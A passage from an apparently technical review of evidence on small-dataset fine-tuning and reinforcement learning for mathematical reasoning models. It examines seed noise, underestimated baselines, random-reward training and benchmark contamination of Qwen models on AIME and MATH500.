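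Guha and colleagues reached this recipe through more than a thousand experiments, most of them with 31,600 examples so that they could change the data while holding its quantity fixed. The choice of examples mattered a great deal at a fixed size. With R1 writing all the traces, the best source of mathematics questions gave an average of 58.8% over three mathematics tests, and the weakest one listed gave 38.6%. Choosing questions by difficulty or response length helped, and filtering out wrong answers made no significant difference, which supports the methods behind s1K and LIMO. However, one or two good sources did better than a mixture of eight or sixteen, which goes against s1K's emphasis on variety. Collecting up to 16 answers to the same question also improved results significantly, so more data can help even when it contains no new questions.

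Studies that vary only the dataset size mostly favour larger sets. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that results improved as the set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples and had not levelled off by 500,000, even with random selection. The tests included two broad exams with thousands of questions, so the results depend far less on a few problems than AIME scores do. Starting from the s1 and LIMO questions improved the trend further, so careful selection and quantity seem to complement each other. LIMO's results with 400, 800 and 2,000 examples also favour larger sets.

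*Input-Time Scaling* (2025) is the exception. Its researchers drew sets of 1,000 and 15,000 examples from the same OpenThoughts data and tried several ways of adding irrelevant material to the questions. The best result with the small set was 76.7% on AIME'24 and 70.0% on AIME'25, compared with 66.7% and 60.0% with the large one. Each gap is only three problems and compares the best of several setups, so these results would mean little alone. But in one matched setup, the larger set also did worse by five points on MATH500 and by nearly 15 on GPQA, about three standard errors in each case. The difference between those two trained models is probably real. It may arise because the training settings suit 1,000 examples better than 15,000, since it is hard to see why more examples of the same quality would otherwise do harm.

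### Claim C: further gains from RL

Open-RS3 is the clearest failure. Its developers applied RL to R1-Distill-1.5B with about 7,000 problems and reported 46.7% on AIME'24. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, against 28.7% for the starting model. If both models vary between seeds by about 4.8 points, the one-point gain has a standard error of 2.1. The true gain could still be four or five points, but not the 18 implied by the original score. A single lucky run is also unlikely to explain that score, which is about three standard deviations above the new average. Choosing the best of many tests or training checkpoints would make such a score much more likely.

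DeepScaleR also started from R1-Distill-1.5B, and its score fell from a reported 43.1% to 37.0%. That is still 8.3 points above the starting model, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found significant gains on many of their tests. But DeepScaleR trained on about 40,000 problems, so its results are stronger evidence for RL on distilled models than for small datasets.

The chart that opens their paper makes the gains look less convincing. It shows the range of improvements that recent methods achieved over R1-Distill-1.5B beside the spread of that model's own scores as the seed, top-p or temperature varies. The improvements fall inside the spread, and according to the caption, the methods "do not significantly outperform the base model". For the seed, however, the chart compares an average with single runs. DeepScaleR's gain is only 1.7 times the standard deviation of one run, so it falls within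 the range of 20 runs. But a difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the gain is almost four times that. The chart's spread is useful for judging comparisons between single runs, since the starting model would beat DeepScaleR in about one in nine of them, but not comparisons between averages. According to the revised abstract, which is more careful, "most" RL approaches yield only modest improvements.

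Li and colleagues trained LIMR by RL on 1,389 selected problems, without distillation. In the retest, it gained 10 points on AIME'24, compared with the reported gain of 15.8, and none on AIME'25. Variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the 10-point gain, because its standard error would be 4.0 points even if both models had the largest seed deviation in the table.

Hochlehnert and colleagues see the same pattern in other models that began with Qwen2.5-Math, and interpret it as overfitting. LIMR's results alone can't establish this, because if the choice of problems leaves an error of nearly five points in the gain on each exam, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about seven. Similar models add less evidence than their number suggests, since they share a starting model and were tested on the same 60 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that RL on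 these models often achieved about as much as Alibaba's own instruction tuning, so a significant gain over the raw model may not be an improvement on what was already available.

Their broader conclusion that SFT is more reliable than RL warrants some caution. They discuss Eurus2 Prime among the supervised models, although they list its training method as RL. The comparison is also uneven, because the SFT models learned from a much stronger model's traces, while Open-RS3 and DeepScaleR had to improve a model already trained on such traces.

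### Starting scores that are too low

A gain can exceed the noise and still be misleading if the starting score is wrong. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed RL papers, including the one on RL from a single example, by comparing their starting scores with Alibaba's published figures or those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the seven, they found the starting scores well below these references. In several, the model after RL scored lower than the reference score for the model before it. They suggest that better prompts, answer extraction and decoding settings could produce much of the improvement without any training. (Prabhu is also an author of the paper by Hochlehnert and colleagues, so the two critiques are not fully independent.)

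One of the papers reported that RL on one example raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 24.4 points, from a starting score of about 49%. The reference score for the starting model is 64.3%, which would reduce the gain to about nine points. That is still about three standard errors on 500 problems.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader questioned the reference score because Alibaba's own paper gives 55.4%. The critics replied that Alibaba had used the full MATH collection, and that two other RL papers also found about 64% on MATH500. The reader also objected that a better testing procedure might add 15 points to the scores before and after training and leave the gain intact, so the critics should have retested the trained models too. The critics agreed that this would be ideal, but said that to their knowledge the papers had not released the weights. The reader concluded that the critique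 showed that the RL papers offer too little evidence, not that their claims are false. That seems right, because the nine-point figure combines a starting score from one procedure with a final score from another, and the true gain could be larger.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified the chat template as one cause of low starting scores. The researchers tested Qwen models on MATH500 with and without the official template, using both greedy decoding and averages of 16 attempts. The template sharply lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, neither of which had been instruction-tuned. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL, and much of the apparent gain only brought it up to the score it had already reached with greedy decoding and no template. The instruction-tuned version, which had already been trained on the format, gained little.

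This fits Wang and colleagues' statement that much of the improvement in their single-example results came from learning the expected answer format. Learning the format explains LIMR's ten points on AIME'24 less convincingly, because Hochlehnert and colleagues left the template out when they tested models without instruction tuning. *Mirage or Method?*, by a separate group (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), links the conflicting results, including the claim that one example can match a full dataset, to how well the starting model already suits the task.

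## Had the Qwen models seen the test problems, and does that explain the gains?

Averaging over seeds cannot correct for contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. The AIME'24 problems were online months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and the MATH500 problems are older. A model trained on a problem and its solution may be able to repeat the answer without working it out.

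### Completing a problem from its opening words

Wu and colleagues tested for such memory directly. They gave the model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem's text and had it continue, with greedy decoding and no chat template. They counted how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem word for word, and how often it went on to give the right answer. The table shows the percentage of problems completed exactly. LiveMathBench is a set of 100 newer problems.

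| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 60% | Llama3.1-8B, from 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 80% | Llama3.1-8B, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 65.8 | 17.8 |
| AIME'24 | 20.0 | 0 | 56.7 | 13.3 |
| AIME'25 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting model for LIMR, was given the first 60% of each problem's text and reproduced the rest for more than half of MATH500 and six of the 30 AIME'24 problems. From the same partial text, it also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH500 problems, against 2.4% for Llama. It still completed 39.2% of MATH500 and five AIME'24 problems when given only the first 40%. It is hard to see how a model could do this without having seen many of the problems. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B had memorized less, completing 21.2% of MATH500 and four AIME'24 problems from 60% of the text.

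The 80% columns show why the test needs a comparison model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five AIME'25 problems, although the exam took place months after the model's release, and Llama completed three. A model can sometimes guess the ending because many AIME problems end with a stock request, such as to find $m+n$ for a fraction $m/n$ in lowest terms. Qwen's 17 completions on AIME'24 therefore don't show that it had memorized all 17 problems, but they are evidence that it had memorized some, because Llama completed only four of the same problems.

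Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the test to Qwen2.5-32B, whose instruction-tuned version was the starting model for s1 and LIMO, and to the newer Qwen3-14B-Base. Given 80% of each MATH500 problem, these models answered 60.0% and 58.2% correctly, compared with 2.8% for a Llama 3 model. On AIME'25, the two Qwen models scored 3.3% and 0%.

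The drop on AIME'25 is weaker evidence than it looks, because AIME problems are much harder and these models would probably miss most of them even with the full text. A model good at mathematics can also sometimes guess the missing fifth of an easy problem and solve it. But a general talent for completing questions doesn't explain the results, since Tu and colleagues found no consistent advantage for Qwen on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. So the 32B model had probably seen much of MATH500, and the problem persists in newer Qwen models.

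### Rewards from a coin toss

This memory may or may not produce the reported gains. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RL, giving each attempt a random reward of 0 or 1. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding attempts that matched a known wrong answer added 24.1 points, and RL on a single correctly labelled example added 26.0, only 4.6 more than random rewards. All these gains start from a score of 49.4%, which Chandak and colleagues consider too low. Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama models and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes harmed their performance.

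Wu and colleagues attribute Qwen's gains to the retrieval of memorized answers. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, combining whole numbers up to 100 with fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five calculation steps and, separately, on 700 with ten, holding back 300 of each for validation. Because the answers often have many decimals, a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. The correct reward therefore gave partial credit:

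$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With this reward the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought marginal gains at best, which the researchers attributed to the model learning the answer format. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

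### Memory or habit?

Shao and colleagues instead attribute the gains to RL strengthening useful habits that Qwen already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for answers without code. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of answers contained code. Making the model begin by announcing a solution in Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, which would explain why strengthening this habit helps some models and not others.

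Code is not the only habit involved. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the MATH500 gain survived.

It is also unclear how rewards assigned by coin toss could strengthen any habit, since on average they favour no answer over another. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach that limit, because its probability would have to rise to 1.02, while rare tokens can reach it easily. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to write. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that this effect is too small to matter, and in their runs Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved more with clipping switched off.

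The arithmetic experiment can't show whether the gains came from memorized test problems or from a strengthened habit. Wu and colleagues reason that if Qwen's existing ability explained the gains, random rewards should also work on problems it hadn't seen. That follows only if the strengthened habit is useful on those problems, and a habit of turning word problems into code helps little when the question is already a formula. The experiment does show that random rewards don't teach Qwen arithmetic, but we would expect that under either explanation.

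New competition problems are a better test because a useful habit should help solve them but memorized answers should not. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME'24, while substitutes for correct rewards changed the AIME'25 score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The smaller gains on the newer test favour the memory explanation, though the difference amounts to only a few problems. But Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a model reciting answers could not do. It stopped writing code when they retold the problems as different stories. The model may remember how to solve certain kinds of problem as well as particular answers, in which case the two explanations overlap.

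Work from 2026 suggests that memorization explains some of the gains from spurious rewards, but not all of them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified middle layers in Qwen2.5 that trigger the retrieval of memorized solutions after training with spurious rewards. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported gains from random rewards on generated arithmetic problems, which had no leaked answers to retrieve. An intermediate version of OLMo-2 started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. That was the largest average gain among twelve versions from the same stage of training. Only three of the twelve gained more than 10 points on average, and one lost 11.8 points.

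In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A model can't learn to solve problems from random tokens, so the training probably changed how it answers.

Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards on a non-Qwen model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and conclude that contamination does not explain the gains. However, they state that this model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH500, the test they used. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, still treats the question as open and lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations.

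### Comparing two years of the same exam

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, looked for contamination by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME'24 than their AIME'25 results would predict, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent university-run competition.

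For a single model, a 10-point gap between two sets of 30 problems could be chance. Finding the gap in many models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same problems, and the 2024 set may have suited language models better than people. Chance is a poor explanation for QwQ-Preview-32B's 40-point gap, but that model had further training after Qwen2.5, so the gap may not come from the model that s1 and LIMO started with.

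AIME'25 is not entirely new either, since Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of its 30 problems online. They say these are mostly easier problems that don't affect the overall results. That is reasonable for the strong models they tested, but a 7B model that solves about six problems will mostly be solving easy ones, so the overlap could affect its score more. Still, neither Qwen model that Wu and colleagues tested could complete any AIME'25 problem from 60% of its text, so there is no sign that they had memorized the exam wording.

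### What memory can add to a gain

Contamination raises the starting model's score as well as the trained model's, so it does not automatically inflate the difference. Suppose a model can solve a share $s$ of the problems by reasoning, a share $c$ has leaked, and the model recalls the answer to a leaked problem it can't solve with probability $\rho$. If leaked and clean problems are equally hard, its score is $s + c\rho(1-s)$. With subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after training, the measured gain is

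$$(s_1 - s_0)(1 - c\rho_1) + c(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(1 - s_0)$$

If training leaves recall unchanged, the second term is zero and contamination makes the gain look smaller. With half the problems leaked and a 40% chance of recalling each leaked problem both before and after training, a true gain of 20 points appears as 16. Contamination can inflate the gain only if training makes recall more likely.

Post-training can revive an advantage from leaked test problems after it has faded. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the original training of small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of the test problems in the first two billion tokens for one version of each model. By the end of this training, the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones. After SFT or RL on clean data, most of the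 contaminated models scored more than two points higher than the clean ones, and the largest lead was about four. After SFT, the advantage appeared only on the leaked tests, as one would expect from recall. The effect is far smaller than the gains of 20 points or more reported for s1 and LIMO, although these models had at most four billion parameters and learned from ordinary worked solutions.

Training can also weaken recall. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained very small models from scratch with different numbers of copies of the MATH test set. SFT on MATH's separate training problems then made the test solutions more predictable to models trained on few copies, and less predictable to those trained on more than ten. Recall was also worse for longer solutions and at higher temperatures, and it disappeared when the researchers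 reworded the problems. If larger models behave similarly, a model that has learned to write thousands of tokens in a new style is less likely to reproduce a memorized solution, though it could still recall the final answer.

The results for s1.1-7B suggest that recall was not the main cause of its gains. The model gained about twice as much on AIME'25 as on AIME'24, whereas better recall of leaked problems should have produced a larger gain on AIME'24. The difference between the two gains could easily be chance, but the AIME'25 gain is large by itself.

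The original s1-32B scored much higher on AIME'24 than on AIME'25, which looks like contamination. But switching to DeepSeek-R1's traces raised the AIME'25 score enough to close most of the gap. R1 was released before the 2025 exam, so it could not have been trained on the answers. Better traces are a more plausible explanation for the gain, although each score comes from a single run.

Recall of leaked answers is a more serious possibility for RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested LIMR, it improved only on AIME'24. This would happen if RL made the model better at recalling leaked answers, but overfitting or chance could also explain it.

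### Small training sets outside the Qwen family

Using the same thousand traces to train a model that shows little sign of contamination would separate the explanations more cleanly. The s1 and LIMO teams trained only Qwen models, so neither reports such a test. R1-Distill-Llama-8B shows that distillation can work on Llama, but DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. *NaturalThoughts* trained both Llama and Qwen models and found its own examples more effective than LIMO's on broad science and knowledge exams. Those results don't show how much a thousand traces would improve Llama at competition mathematics. The evidence for Claim A therefore comes almost entirely from Qwen models. If the same training failed on Llama, that would not prove that contamination explains Qwen's gains, because Llama is also weaker at mathematics, and both teams' explanation requires a starting model that already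 has the knowledge.

### Test problems in the training set itself

Leakage through the small training set would be more damaging, because it raises the trained model's score but not the starting score. It can also be hard to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a standard detection method worked well on a model whose SFT data contained test problems, but performed near chance after further RL.

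Muennighoff and colleagues guarded against this with an 8-gram filter, which removes training questions that share eight consecutive words with a problem from AIME'24, MATH500 or GPQA. The filter catches copies but can miss problems that have been reworded, translated or given different numbers. Kocyigit and Yildirim cite earlier work in which paraphrased and translated test problems also inflated scores. This is a risk for s1K because it draws on older AIME exams and the MATH collection, which are likely to contain problems very similar to those in the tests.

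A stricter filter can discard training examples unnecessarily, because unrelated competition problems can share stock phrases. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a more recent training recipe, checks about 20 eight-word phrases from each test problem and discards a training example only if it contains at least half of them. This keeps examples that share just one common phrase but lets through more partial copies, and the paper acknowledges that some risk remains.

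For AIME'25, the dates protect against overlap with the training set better than any filter. Muennighoff and colleagues chose the s1K questions before the exam took place in February 2025, so s1K could contain similar earlier problems but not the exam itself.
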